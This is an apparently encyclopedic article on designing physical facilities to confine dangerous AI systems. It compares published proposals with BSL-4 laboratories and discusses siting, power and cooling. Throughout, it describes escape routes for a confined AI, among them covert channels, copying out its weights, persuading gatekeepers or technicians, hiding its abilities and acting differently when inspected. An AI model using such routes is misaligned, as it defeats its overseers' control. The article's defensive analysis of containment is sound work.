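# The physical design of facilities for confining dangerous AI systems

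## What an AI confinement facility is and who has proposed one

An AI confinement facility is a building, with its machines, staff and rules, meant to prevent an artificial intelligence system from acting on the outside world or exchanging unauthorised information with it. Proponents intend such facilities for systems they consider too dangerous for an ordinary data centre, because the systems might work against their operators or could be used as weapons if stolen. They usually envisage a remote, guarded site with simple automatic machinery, a means of destroying the contents and no network connection. Published proposals vary considerably in how much of this design they specify.

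The word "confinement" comes from computer security. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how someone could run a program on private data and be sure it passed none of that data to a third party. He noticed that a program can leak data through paths not meant for communication, which he called covert channels. For example, it can vary how heavily it loads a shared machine. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied the problem to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011). He defines AI confinement as keeping an AI system in an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the authority in charge has approved the exchange.

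The last clause of that definition creates the main difficulty, because an AI that nobody may question is useless, however well confined. Every proposal therefore leaves some approved channel open, and the debate is over how much communication it can allow. Yampolskiy hopes only that a better confinement protocol might delay the harm from very capable AI while people benefit from it.

As of October 2026, no confinement facility appears to exist or to be publicly planned, though a classified one might leave little trace. The closest thing to a call for construction is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which warned that the United States might need to start building a fully secure, gigawatt-scale AI data centre within months. Harris and Harris had toured commercial data centres with former special-forces operators, and they wanted a new building designed to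 be secure from the start.

### What there is to confine

A large AI model consists of weights, numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), which proposes a design for isolating hostile AI, lists 176 billion weights for the open model BLOOM and 405 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1, and repeats a rumour that GPT-4 has more than a trillion. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1's weights take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The file does nothing by itself, but anyone who copies it can run the model on any large enough set of machines.

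Those machines are mostly accelerator chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Ordinary processors (CPUs) queue the incoming requests, distribute them among the GPUs, move data between CPU and GPU memory, and control the model's access to disks, networks and outside services. Because the model's traffic with the outside world passes through the CPUs, a designer can place controls there to allow or block it.

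Power and cooling equipment makes up much of the rest of the building. A modern accelerator draws about a kilowatt, nearly all of which becomes heat that fans, pumps and chillers must remove. Cables and pipes therefore have to pass through the walls, however thick they are, and their number depends on what the facility is for. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, eleven chips can hold the weights of Llama 3.1, so a building used only to run and study one finished model of that size could be small. Training a new model takes many thousands of chips. The gigawatt site that Harris and Harris describe would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and it would be hard to bury, hide or run without a grid connection.

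### What the facility has to stop

The facility must keep the AI's weights from leaving, and a large file makes this easier. Copying 810 gigabytes takes a little under two hours over a line that carries one gigabit per second, but about two hundred years over a covert channel of one kilobit per second. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) therefore suggests making the program deliberately large compared with the network links and flash drives of its day. But he notes that GPT-3, which he puts at roughly 175 gigabytes by assuming one byte per weight, could already have left over a mobile connection or on a flash drive, and that a capable AI might compress itself. He thinks compressing itself would take the AI time and that observers might see it happening.

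Messages and code are much harder to contain than model weights. The same one-kilobit-per-second channel that would need two centuries to transmit the weights could transmit a ten-kilobyte program in eighty seconds. The guidelines for AI containers by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) list information leakage and cyberattacks from inside the container among the threats it must withstand. Code can also spread without a network connection. Turchin gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer virus that entered Iran's infrastructure on a flash drive.

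The AI could also act through the staff. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong gives this danger the most attention. His paper *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls persuasion the most dangerous tool of a boxed AI. His evidence is a set of role-playing experiments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who played a confined AI over a text channel while another person played the gatekeeper and stood to earn ten dollars by keeping him in. Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five attempts. Five games with ten dollars at stake prove little about trained guards working under a written procedure, but they do show that simply telling the gatekeeper to refuse is a less reliable safeguard than it sounds, even against a human player. Armstrong adds that the AI might hand over valuable technology with a hidden flaw, or become so useful to the economy that nobody dares to switch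 it off. Mickens and colleagues add that the model could persuade technicians to install extra hardware, so they want inspectors to look for new equipment as well as for damage to the old.

Finally, outsiders may break in to steal the system or free it. Harris and Harris report that insiders at leading AI laboratories told them foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. The insiders are anonymous, so it is hard to know how much weight to give "regularly", but Harris and Harris also cite public cases of attempted and successful espionage, including that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. Turchin worries that an employee could take the code for selfish reasons and run it without any protection. A sympathiser who wanted to release the AI would need much the same access as a thief.

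### The proposals

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), written before large models were a concern, K. Eric Drexler proposed a sealed laboratory for research on assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could build objects atom by atom and, in some versions, copy themselves. The laboratory would be a tiny device that its user controlled through a computer. It would let out information but not matter, and would destroy its contents if anyone tried to break it open. This design suits assemblers because they are physical objects that a wall can hold back. It would not work for AI, because everything dangerous that might leave an AI facility, whether weights, code or advice, is information.

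Armstrong's paper on oracle AI (a system that only answers questions) contains the best-known sketch of a physical box. The computer sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, filled with inert gas or kept under vacuum. It has no manipulators and little or no control over moving parts, so it cannot start manufacturing anything. High explosives surround the cage, with a gatekeeper willing to set them off, and a concrete bunker encloses everything. Armstrong prefers "dumb" precautions to clever ones because, he writes, an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs."

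Armstrong describes all of this in one paragraph, which leaves engineering questions open. A computer in a vacuum has no air to cool it, so a liquid loop has to pass through the cage, and the loop needs pumps, which are moving parts. The power cable also has to pass through the cage, and it can carry signals. The explosives depend on a gatekeeper, whom the rest of the paper treats as open to persuasion. Armstrong would probably accept the last point, since he claims only that a good physical box leaves persuasion as the AI's only way out, which he considers a real gain. He also argues that people could agree on a boxed oracle more easily than on an autonomous AI. Groups with opposed values would each build their own values into an autonomous system, but all of them would want an oracle that stays in its box and answers accurately.

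Armstrong would limit what can still get out by restricting the oracle's output, in the extreme case to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits, so a thousand of them could smuggle out roughly 200 bytes. That is very little for code but may still be enough to steer people, because the content of honest-looking answers can influence readers, as Armstrong concedes.

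Turchin sets out to collect every known idea for boxing an AI and arranges more than fifty of them on the model of a nuclear power plant. In a plant, the physics of the reactor resists a runaway reaction, monitoring systems shut the reactor down at the first sign of one, barriers hold in what escapes, and measures outside the plant limit the damage. His AI version has four corresponding levels of defence:

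1. The AI's own design limits what a failure can do.
2. Monitors and circuit breakers watch for a "treacherous turn", the moment at which the system starts to work against its operators.
3. Isolation keeps the system away from the outside world.
4. If it escapes anyway, people outside still have some means of stopping it.

Most of the building's features belong to the isolation level, where Turchin lists a remote site, physical protection against outside networks, safeguards against theft, and a narrow, delayed output channel. The AI could have a static, outdated copy of the internet instead of a live connection. For remoteness, he suggests the Moon, which has no internet for the AI to find, then Mars, where signal delay would rule out quick access to websites, and finally Pluto, from which the AI could hardly communicate at all. He states openly that he ignores cost.

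Turchin thinks that if boxing actually becomes necessary, the operators have most likely already failed, and he gives the box only low odds of holding a malevolent system. He also acknowledges a weakness in the nuclear comparison. Several safeguards multiply protection only if they fail independently, and Yudkowsky has objected that a sufficiently capable agent could find its way through or around all of them, which neutrons do not try to do. Turchin concludes that many layers might hold an AI of roughly human ability for a restricted number of uses, but would probably not hold a superintelligent one.

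Guillotine comes from computer engineers and describes the machine in far more detail than the building. A hypervisor is software that lets one computer host other programs in isolation from each other. In ordinary hardware, the hypervisor and its guests share processor cores and caches, where each leaves traces that can leak to the other. Mickens and colleagues want to give the AI its own cores and memory, with no wiring to the memory the hypervisor runs in. The hypervisor's cores can pause the AI's cores, read and change their contents, or power them down. To use a GPU, disk or network, the model writes a request into a small shared area of memory, and a hypervisor core examines the request before passing it on.

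The proposal surrounds this with a physical layer that includes a control console on private wiring, switches that disconnect the network and power cables, and equipment that can destroy the installation. This layer has six isolation levels, ranging from normal operation to destruction. Beyond the physical layer, the proposal calls for laws that would require operators to run dangerous models on such hardware, and inspectors would check the hardware in person.

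Guillotine presents itself as the first known work to set out AI confinement at this level of systems detail. Armstrong had supposed that people already knew how to handle the physical side and that more study of it would bring only minor gains. Guillotine is good evidence against this view, since the leaks it tries to close run through caches and memory, which a bunker does not protect. The design also has large gaps. It requires purpose-designed chips and relies on a detector of AI misbehaviour that it treats as a black box, with only sketches of how one might work. It covers finished models but not training, and it offers little on where the building should stand or who should guard it.

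Guillotine is not fully sealed either, because in normal operation the model may reach a network through monitored ports. The hypervisor identifies itself to the computer at the other end, so that computer can take extra precautions with the traffic. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), the Harvard research centre that Mickens directs, describes the design as air-gapped, which would mean that it has no network connection. A builder who wanted a true air gap would have to remove the ports.

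Some writers focus on an AI's motivation instead of its confinement. In *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents*, the historian Michael Bess (2022) presents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of "humble AI", a system that pursues human preferences but is never fully certain what they are, which should leave people in ultimate control. Proponents of confinement mostly accept the value of this approach. Armstrong writes that a complete solution to the AI motivation problem would also solve the oracle problem, and Turchin treats confinement as an auxiliary defence. The case for a facility depends on the possibility that nobody will have such a solution, or be able to verify it, when the first dangerous system is ready to run.

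### How confinement differs from data-centre security

An ordinary secure data centre protects what is inside from people outside. Its fences, guards, badges and encryption are designed on the assumption that the software on the servers is either harmless or somebody else's tool. Mickens and colleagues contrast Guillotine with a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, which sets out five security levels for protecting model weights from theft. In Guillotine, the attacker is the model itself, which is already inside and may be examining the sandbox for a way out.

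The two aims overlap but can also conflict. At the upper levels of the Nevo scheme, the model runs inside a confidential computing environment, hardware that hides a program's memory from other software on the same machine. This is a sensible way to stop a corrupt administrator from copying the weights. Guillotine, however, requires a supervisor that can read all of the model's memory at any time. A confinement facility needs both, which probably means putting the supervisor inside the protected environment and guarding the supervisor as closely as the weights.

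Priorities in an emergency also differ. Commercial operators pay for backup generators and duplicate network lines to keep the service running, and their engineers expect to log in from home when something breaks. In a confinement facility, each duplicate line or remote login gives the AI another possible way out. Guillotine's hypervisor takes the whole system offline when it hits an unexpected fault.

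Harris and Harris's report belongs partly to each tradition. It is mainly about espionage and sabotage by China, and most of its security chapters deal with threats that a military data centre also faces, such as compromised components, disloyal staff and stray electronic emissions. But it also has a chapter on AI control, and they accept that superintelligence may prove uncontrollable. The two concerns are harder to combine because Harris and Harris want construction to start quickly, since a rival may get there first, while a facility meant to hold a hostile AI needs time for testing before anything dangerous goes into it.

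## High-containment laboratories as the model

Operators of laboratories that study deadly pathogens test the building before anything dangerous enters it, as operators of an AI confinement facility would need to. Pathogens can copy themselves, so a very small leak may start an outbreak, much as one stolen copy of an AI's weights is as good as the original. Staff still go in and out every day, and their work produces useful results. Governments have regulated and inspected these laboratories for decades, so there is a record of how they fail.

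### How a laboratory gets its level

The United States sorts laboratories into four biosafety levels. At level 1 (BSL-1), staff handle microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. BSL-2 is for agents of moderate risk, such as *Salmonella*, and BSL-3 is for those that can spread through the air and may kill, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. BSL-4 is for agents such as the Marburg virus. These agents spread easily through the air, cause severe or fatal disease and typically have no vaccine or treatment, according to a policy of the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US work on the most dangerous pathogens (*Biosafety Level 4 (BSL‑4)/Animal BSL‑4 (ABSL‑4) Laboratory Facility Verification Requirements*, 2023).

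Assessors first consider how easily the pathogen infects people, how ill it makes them, how it spreads and where the sample came from. Then they look at the planned work. A clinic can test a patient's sample for anthrax at BSL-2, but a laboratory that grows the bacterium in large quantities needs BSL-3. When data on a pathogen are lacking, assessors are supposed to choose stricter safeguards, even though these may turn out to be unnecessary.

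The US guidance on high-containment laboratories is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), 6th edition, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. The manual is advisory, and its core principle is risk assessment, since no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. Laboratories that hold certain listed agents must also follow federal regulations, under which they should consider the manual when writing their safety plans.

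The World Health Organization (WHO) has gone further and dropped the numbered levels. *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, from the biosafety professionals' association ABSA, says that BSL-2 and BSL-3 became "heightened control measures" and BSL-4 became "maximum containment measures". WHO thought the numbered levels had led people to assume that a pathogen's risk group directly determined the laboratory's level, when the risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) therefore reserves maximum containment for work that combines the most dangerous agents with a high likelihood of exposure. Few such laboratories exist, because they are very expensive to build and run and most work does not need them.

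### From the outer door to the pathogen

A BSL-4 laboratory occupies its own building or a clearly separated zone inside a secure one. People enter through an airlock with interlocked doors that cannot both open at once. They take off all their own clothes, including shoes, and put on laboratory clothing. They shower on the way out before dressing again. WHO forbids anyone to work alone and requires some means of watching and recording the people inside.

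High-containment laboratories use one of two designs. In a cabinet laboratory, the pathogen stays inside a line of airtight cabinets, and staff handle it through strong rubber gloves attached to ports. In a suit laboratory, staff wear sealed full-body suits with breathing air piped in from outside and work at open-fronted cabinets. The air supply keeps the suit at a higher pressure than the room, so air flows out through a small tear and keeps the pathogen from getting in. When the wearer leaves, a chemical shower disinfects the suit.

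Exhaust fans remove more air from a high-containment laboratory than supply fans deliver, which keeps the laboratory at a lower pressure than the corridors around it. Air therefore flows inward through every open door and crack, including cracks nobody has found. Designers can also lower the pressure in steps from the least contaminated area to the most contaminated one.

Exhaust air passes through two independent high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters, one behind the other, before it reaches the outdoors, so the second still works if the first fails. A filter that meets the usual US standard catches at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, which is close to the size that slips through most easily. If the second filter does as well on what remains, about 9 particles in 100 million get past both (0.03% of 0.03%).

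Solid waste leaves through an autoclave, a steam steriliser with one door on each side of the wall. Items that steam would ruin go through a fumigation chamber or another treatment. Liquid waste from the showers, cabinets and suit area needs heat or chemical treatment before discharge, and WHO wants staff to verify that a treatment has worked each time they use it. *Checklist BSL4* (2021), a US inspection form, requires written procedures for every validated method and for everything that might be contaminated, from protective clothing and animal bedding to the effluent.

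The fans need electricity, so a power cut threatens containment. WHO requires emergency power and dedicated supply lines for all critical safety equipment, and the Federal Select Agent Program makes laboratories test the changeover. They simulate the failure of supply and exhaust fans, switch to backup power and back, and show that no air flowed out across the containment boundary at any stage. They repeat the test every 365 days and after any major change, including changes to the programming of the building's control system. Each year they also recalibrate the pressure gauges, check every alarm and test the decontamination equipment with biological indicators, usually strips that carry hardy spores.

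### What carries over to AI

Several parts of the AI proposals have obvious counterparts in a high-containment laboratory. Turchin's narrow, delayed output channel corresponds to the exhaust duct, and Guillotine's hypervisor, which examines each request from the model, corresponds to the filter. Counterparts for the other parts are easy to find, but few of the matches are close.

| BSL-4 laboratory | AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
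|---|---|---|
| Airlock and disinfectant tank | Checkpoint for drives and equipment | Disinfectant works on microbes in general, but no treatment makes an unknown file safe |
| Inward airflow | Air gap or one-way link | Nothing pushes data back in through an unnoticed gap |
| Two exhaust filters in series | Two checks on each message | One message may be able to fool both |
| Sealed cabinet or suit | Separate processors and memory, with staff at a console | Staff still read what the AI writes |
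| Waste steriliser | Destruction of old drives and chips | A fairly good match |
| Backup power for fans | Backup power for locks and sensors | Power also keeps the AI running |
| Yearly re-verification | Repeated hardware inspections | Inspectors can check the hardware, but the AI may behave differently while they watch |

As with Turchin's layers of defence, the calculation for two HEPA filters holds only if they fail independently. Particles get past a filter largely by chance, but an AI may work out how to fool a whole class of checkers. Making the second checker different from the first helps, though the AI can still look for a message that fools both. Each rejection gives it a clue, which is a reason to tell it as little as possible about why a message failed.

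Inward airflow, which protects a laboratory even from faults nobody knows about, has no real digital equivalent. If a laboratory wall has an undetected crack, air leaks in rather than out, but an undetected wireless chip in an AI facility can carry data out as easily as in. A one-way link, hardware that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, controls only the cable on which it is installed.

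A high-containment laboratory has a duplicate power supply because an outage would stop its fans while the pathogen remained alive. An AI, however, stops running when it loses power, so the designer of an AI facility would want backup power for the locks, cameras and alarms, on circuits that cannot feed the accelerators.

The most serious mismatch is in what the two facilities produce. A BSL-4 laboratory mainly produces knowledge, which can leave over an ordinary data cable because pathogens can't travel through one, and people outside may not need the results for months. An AI's answers are both the product and the hazard, and many users want them within seconds. Laboratory staff can also check whether a decontamination treatment worked by culturing a sample and seeing whether anything grows. No comparable test exists for text or code, because the same output may be harmless to one reader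 and harmful to another.

A pathogen gets out when somebody makes a mistake or something breaks. It does not plan, persuade a technician or search the building for faults. The laboratories' accident record gives an idea of how often containment fails when nothing inside is trying to escape, and an AI facility engineered to the same standard would probably fail more often.

### How laboratories have failed

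In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched journals and public reports and found 309 infections among people who worked or studied in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 accidental escapes. The escapes included three each of the anthrax bacterium, the SARS virus and poliovirus, and one of the smallpox virus. The count of escapes includes minor releases that went no further than the room around the safety cabinet.

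The survey attributes 69.3% of the infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment. That figure depends heavily on a single type of *Salmonella*, which accounts for 154 of the infections, including an outbreak of 109 cases in US teaching and clinical laboratories. All but four of the 154 are classed as procedural. Without them, procedural errors explain about 64 of the remaining 155 infections, or 41%, and most of the others are needlestick injuries, spills and cases with no known cause. The classification also has no category for a failed fan, filter or valve, so it cannot show how infections divide between human and mechanical failure.

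Only three of the 309 infections involved pathogens from the highest risk group. This may reflect good containment or how few people work with such pathogens, and the survey has no count of working hours that would settle the question. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a review of how such laboratories are certified, lists a SARS escape from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan in 2003.

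Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, so public reports must miss many of them. Canada does require reporting, and in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) counted 928 reported events there between 2016 and 2022, of which 361 were confirmed exposures. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, describe nine incidents that led to infection. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens. Experience clearly does not prevent every accident, but these cases do not show that it is useless, because the same is probably true of laboratory staff in general.

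In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a viral disease of livestock, broke out on two farms near Pirbright in southern England. At a high-containment site there, the Institute for Animal Health did research on small amounts of the virus, and the company Merial grew it in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine. In *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, Spratt (2007) had very little doubt that the outbreak came from the site, since both organisations had been using the strain and experts did not believe that it was circulating in nature. The outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five points in its genetic sequence and from the institute's at six, a difference too small to show which organisation was the source.

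Investigators suspected the drains after finding nothing wrong with the air handling or the filters. Both organisations treated their liquid waste with chemicals, then sent it through old pipes to a shared plant for a second treatment. Merial's site director agreed that live virus was probably still present after the first treatment. The pipes were therefore part of the containment, but it seems nobody had regularly inspected them thoroughly, and they very likely leaked. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, thought the most likely source was a pipe that tree roots had broken into, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). Personnel Today reported that the regulator found no evidence of a permit system for digging around Merial's discharge pipe. Vehicles then carried contaminated soil down a lane close to the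 first farm.

This was probably an equipment failure, but management had allowed it to develop. People at the site had worried about the pipes for several years, and the institute, Merial and the agriculture department had discussed replacing them but had not found the money. The institute's biosafety officer apparently did not know that Merial's waste was likely to contain live virus. The department licensed and inspected the institute and also funded about 65% of its work. But Spratt noted that nobody had shown by experiment that live virus reached the soil, and he thought the cause might never be established.

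The 2014 anthrax incident at CDC, the agency that helps to write the US manual, was a failure of procedure. Staff in a BSL-3 laboratory treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical and put a sample in growth medium to check that none had survived. They read the result after 24 hours, which was too early, and sent the material to laboratories at a lower containment level. Colleagues there handled it without the protection that live anthrax requires. The agency considered dozens of employees possibly exposed, but none fell ill. In its own investigation, it mainly blamed the lack of an approved, written plan for the work.

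In the summer of 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, in north-western China, used out-of-date disinfectant on its exhaust gas while growing *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes fever and joint pain. Wind carried the surviving bacteria across the neighbourhood, and by September 2020 city health officials had confirmed more than 3,000 infections. That is about ten times the total in the survey by Blacksell and colleagues, which counts infections only among laboratory workers and students. The filters and fans of a BSL-4 laboratory might have prevented the Lanzhou infections, but the immediate fault was again procedural.

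In each of these cases, the trouble began where material left containment after a treatment meant to make it safe. Merial had not convincingly validated its treatment, the anthrax laboratory checked the result too early, and the Lanzhou factory used a disinfectant that no longer worked properly. For an AI facility, the equivalent step is the check on outgoing messages, which is harder to validate than any of these treatments. Pirbright is also a reason for inspectors to examine cooling pipes and any services shared with neighbours as carefully as the network boundary.

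Scale matters too, since Merial and the Lanzhou factory grew bacteria or viruses in industrial quantities. An AI facility that answered questions for the public would resemble them more than it would a research laboratory. If it sent out a million messages a day, 1% of them were dangerous, and its checks missed only one dangerous message in 10,000, an average of one dangerous message would still get out every day.

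### Biosafety levels in AI policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, brought the analogy into corporate policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined AI Safety Levels (ASL), which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet give much practical help to someone planning harm. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that could act autonomously to a limited extent. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these definitions are not a guide to its current rules.

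Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) followed the biosafety model only in part. Higher levels called for better protection of the weights and tighter limits on use, but they did not prescribe a special building. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was selling access to the model over the internet, whereas BSL-3 laboratories do not give the public access to their pathogens. Selling access makes sense under a policy that mainly addressed theft and misuse, but the policy offers little help to someone designing a facility for a hostile AI.

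*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) stays closer to the physical meaning. It briefly compares AI containment to the four biosafety levels and suggests measures, including boxing and air gaps, that become stricter as systems become more dangerous. The paper offers this as a principle, so a builder would still have to decide what each level requires.

The best reason to borrow from biosafety is that it makes containment proportionate to danger. If every AI system needed a bunker, developers would resist the rule and governments would probably not enforce it. A graded scheme reserves the most expensive measures for the most dangerous systems, and scientists in biological laboratories already accept severe restrictions on a small part of their work. The US manual also contains summaries of the hazards of known pathogens, with recommended precautions, and more than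 200 specialists contributed to the current edition. With a similar public reference for types of AI system, companies would at least not each have to grade their own models by their own scale.

The operators of a BSL-4 laboratory have to show that its design works, including when fans and power fail, before staff bring in a pathogen. The same rule for AI would require developers to finish and test the facility before training or loading a dangerous model. It would rule out the common practice of building a system first and adding protection once tests reveal a problem.

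Choosing a containment level is harder for AI developers than for laboratory staff, who usually know what they are about to receive. Doctors had seen what the Marburg virus does to people before anyone had to choose a laboratory for it. A developer learns what a new AI model can do by testing it, and by then the model already exists and may be able to hide some of its abilities. A developer who takes "containment first" seriously must either guess the level in advance from smaller or older models or put every new frontier model under the strictest containment until the tests are complete. The second option follows the biosafety rule for poorly understood agents, but it would be very expensive and would remove much of the appeal of a graded scheme.

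Another objection is that AI confinement should be modelled on biosecurity, which deals with theft, misuse and deliberate release, rather than biosafety, which deals with accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, which concerns AI's effect on biological work rather than the confinement of AI, notes that the two overlap, because tracking dangerous materials and limiting who can reach them reduces both kinds of risk. But most of the engineering in a BSL-4 building is there to stop accidents, and it is much weaker against deliberate acts. Spratt conceded that a determined worker could take a small amount of virus out of Pirbright and that this is difficult to prevent at any such site. This residual risk would become a central one if an AI could win over one member of staff.

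WHO abandoned numbered levels because risk depends on the work as well as the microbe, and the same reasoning applies to AI. Anthropic adopted numbered levels three years after WHO dropped them, and they have the same weakness. A model that answers fixed exam questions on an isolated machine is less dangerous than the same model writing code that engineers will run elsewhere. Guillotine's isolation levels handle this better because they describe the restrictions on the system at a given moment, and operators can tighten them without first deciding what kind of AI they have.

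## Choosing the site

Operators can tighten the restrictions on an AI system within minutes, but they cannot move the building after it is built. Most proposals place it somewhere remote. A remote site is expensive, and it protects against some dangers much better than others.

### What distance can do

A remote site helps most against intruders, because guards have time to respond while an attacker crosses several kilometres of empty, watched ground. It also deprives eavesdroppers of cover. Harris and Harris warn that surveillance teams in a city can pass for ordinary businesses while they aim laser microphones at an office. The former special-operations and intelligence staff they interviewed recommended undeveloped land far from dense cities. Stray electronic signals also weaken with distance. In open air, a receiver ten times as far away picks up about a hundredth of the power.

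A remote site also has fewer outside wireless networks within range of a smuggled phone or forgotten wireless chip. An office district may have dozens, while an empty desert used to have none. But some satellites now exchange text messages with ordinary phones, so even a building in the desert needs radio shielding.

Staff at an isolated station meet few strangers, which makes it harder for a foreign agent or a sympathiser to befriend them. But isolation could also help the AI, because bored, lonely people far from their families may be easier to persuade. Nobody seems to have tested this. Short tours of duty would reduce the strain, though more people would then know the inside of the building.

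Finally, distance protects the neighbours if the operators have to destroy the contents with explosives. The safe distance from a blast grows with the cube root of the charge, so eight times as much explosive needs twice the distance. A common American military rule sets the distance to homes at 40 feet times the cube root of the charge in pounds, which gives about 160 metres for one tonne. Flying debris can require a greater distance.

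A remote site doesn't help if the AI has a working data link. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message to a server 5,000 kilometres away and its reply take about a twentieth of a second. The AI could copy itself over a gigabit line in the same two hours from a desert as from a city. A remote site may even make such a link more likely, because experts who don't want to live there will ask to log in from home.

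### Why a reactor's exclusion zone is a poor guide

Nuclear regulators use a method to decide how much empty land a dangerous building needs. In the United States, each power reactor has an exclusion area where the operator controls who may be present. The license applicant assumes a severe accident and calculates the radiation dose at the area's boundary. Someone who stood there for the worst two hours must not receive more than 25 rem, roughly 80 times what an average person receives from natural sources in a year. The boundary is typically less than a mile from the reactor. A second, larger zone must have few enough residents for the authorities to protect them, and the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people must be at least a third farther from the reactor than that zone's outer edge.

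Turchin cites a much larger distance, a 30-kilometre exclusion zone, as one of a nuclear plant's outer defences. Soviet authorities set up a zone of that size around Chernobyl after the 1986 accident, but ordinary plants do not have one when they open.

The reactor calculation works because radioactive material spreads out and decays. Turchin himself points out that an escaped AI would instead grow as it acquired resources. A copy that reached a rented server on another continent would be no weaker than one that reached the next village, so no radius makes an escape acceptable. A builder can use the reactor method for the explosives and for fumes from burning batteries and electronics, and the rest of the empty land is for the guards.

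### The Moon, Mars and Pluto

Turchin suggests the Moon, Mars and Pluto as sites because signals to and from Earth are delayed and there is no local internet. But spacecraft have already sent data from these distances, and their transmission rates can be used to estimate how long it would take to send a model the size of Llama 3.1 (810 gigabytes) to Earth.

| Site | One-way signal delay | Journey from Earth | Time to send 810 gigabytes |
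|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | About 3 days | Under 3 hours, at the 622 megabits per second that a NASA laser reached from lunar orbit in 2013 |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 9 months, with a good departure date every 26 months | About 3 days, at the 25 megabits per second that NASA's Psyche probe reached in 2024 from Mars's average distance |
| Pluto | 4 to 7 hours | 9.5 years for the New Horizons probe | 100 to 200 years, at New Horizons' 1 to 2 kilobits per second |

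A site far enough from Earth to delay signals by several minutes would stop the AI from breaking into a computer on Earth by trial and error, but the AI could still send a complete program that runs at full speed on arrival. Even from Pluto, a ten-kilobyte program would take only about a minute to transmit. A site on Pluto would protect Earth through its slow radio link, and an engineer could install a slow link at a site in Nevada instead.

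An off-Earth site also needs equipment that a designer on Earth would ban. The operators can reach it only by radio, so the AI has to sit close to a transmitter powerful enough to send signals to Earth. A crew or a robot would have to replace failed chips and pumps. A crew would need a base to live in, and a robot would put the moving arms that Armstrong wanted to keep out near the AI. In an emergency the operators could not pull out a cable, and an order to shut down would take up to 22 minutes to reach Mars.

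Heat is a further problem, because the Moon has no air or water to carry it away. A radiator at 60 °C sheds roughly 600 watts per square metre. A computer that draws 30 kilowatts would need about 50 square metres, which is feasible, but a gigawatt data centre would need more than 1.5 square kilometres. The Moon would make theft harder, but a well-guarded building on Earth with no network connection gives most of that protection and lets the operators make repairs.

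### Power, cooling and repairs

The resources a site on Earth must supply depend mainly on whether people will train a model there or only run one. Harris and Harris estimate that an H100, an Nvidia accelerator, draws about 1,340 watts, including its share of the server's power, and that cooling and electrical losses add 10% to 30%. Eleven H100s can hold the weights of Llama 3.1, but the model also needs working memory and the chips usually come in servers of eight, so two servers are a realistic minimum. They would draw about 28 kilowatts with cooling, roughly as much as two dozen American homes.

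The best current models may be much larger, and their developers rarely publish the size. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips has more than 13 terabytes of memory, enough for five trillion weights at two bytes each with some left over. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, or 160 with a generous allowance for cooling, so a large diesel generator should be able to power one copy of almost any current model. One copy could serve a research team but not the public, which suits a building where somebody has to check each message.

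Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on up to 16,384 H100s. By the same arithmetic, those chips drew up to 28 megawatts, about a thousand times as much as the two servers. The research institute Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in August 2025 that the largest training runs used 100 to 150 megawatts and that this figure was more than doubling every year. If so, the largest runs in late 2026 use a few hundred megawatts, about two thousand times as much as the single Blackwell rack. Harris and Harris discuss a national project of three to five gigawatts, enough for about two million H100s.

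A small site could make its own electricity. A generator running at 28 kilowatts burns around 65,000 litres of diesel a year, which two or three road tankers can deliver. A site for training AI systems needs a power station or a major grid connection. Harris and Harris found that new gas plants of several hundred megawatts take five to seven years to set up, though their interviewees thought it could be done in just over two years without permit and supply delays.

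Evaporative cooling uses about 1.5 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour the machines consume. The two servers would need only a cubic metre of water a day, and fans and a sealed loop could cool them without evaporating any. A one-gigawatt site cooled entirely by evaporation would use some 36,000 cubic metres a day, so a site of that size in a desert would almost certainly need a different cooling system.

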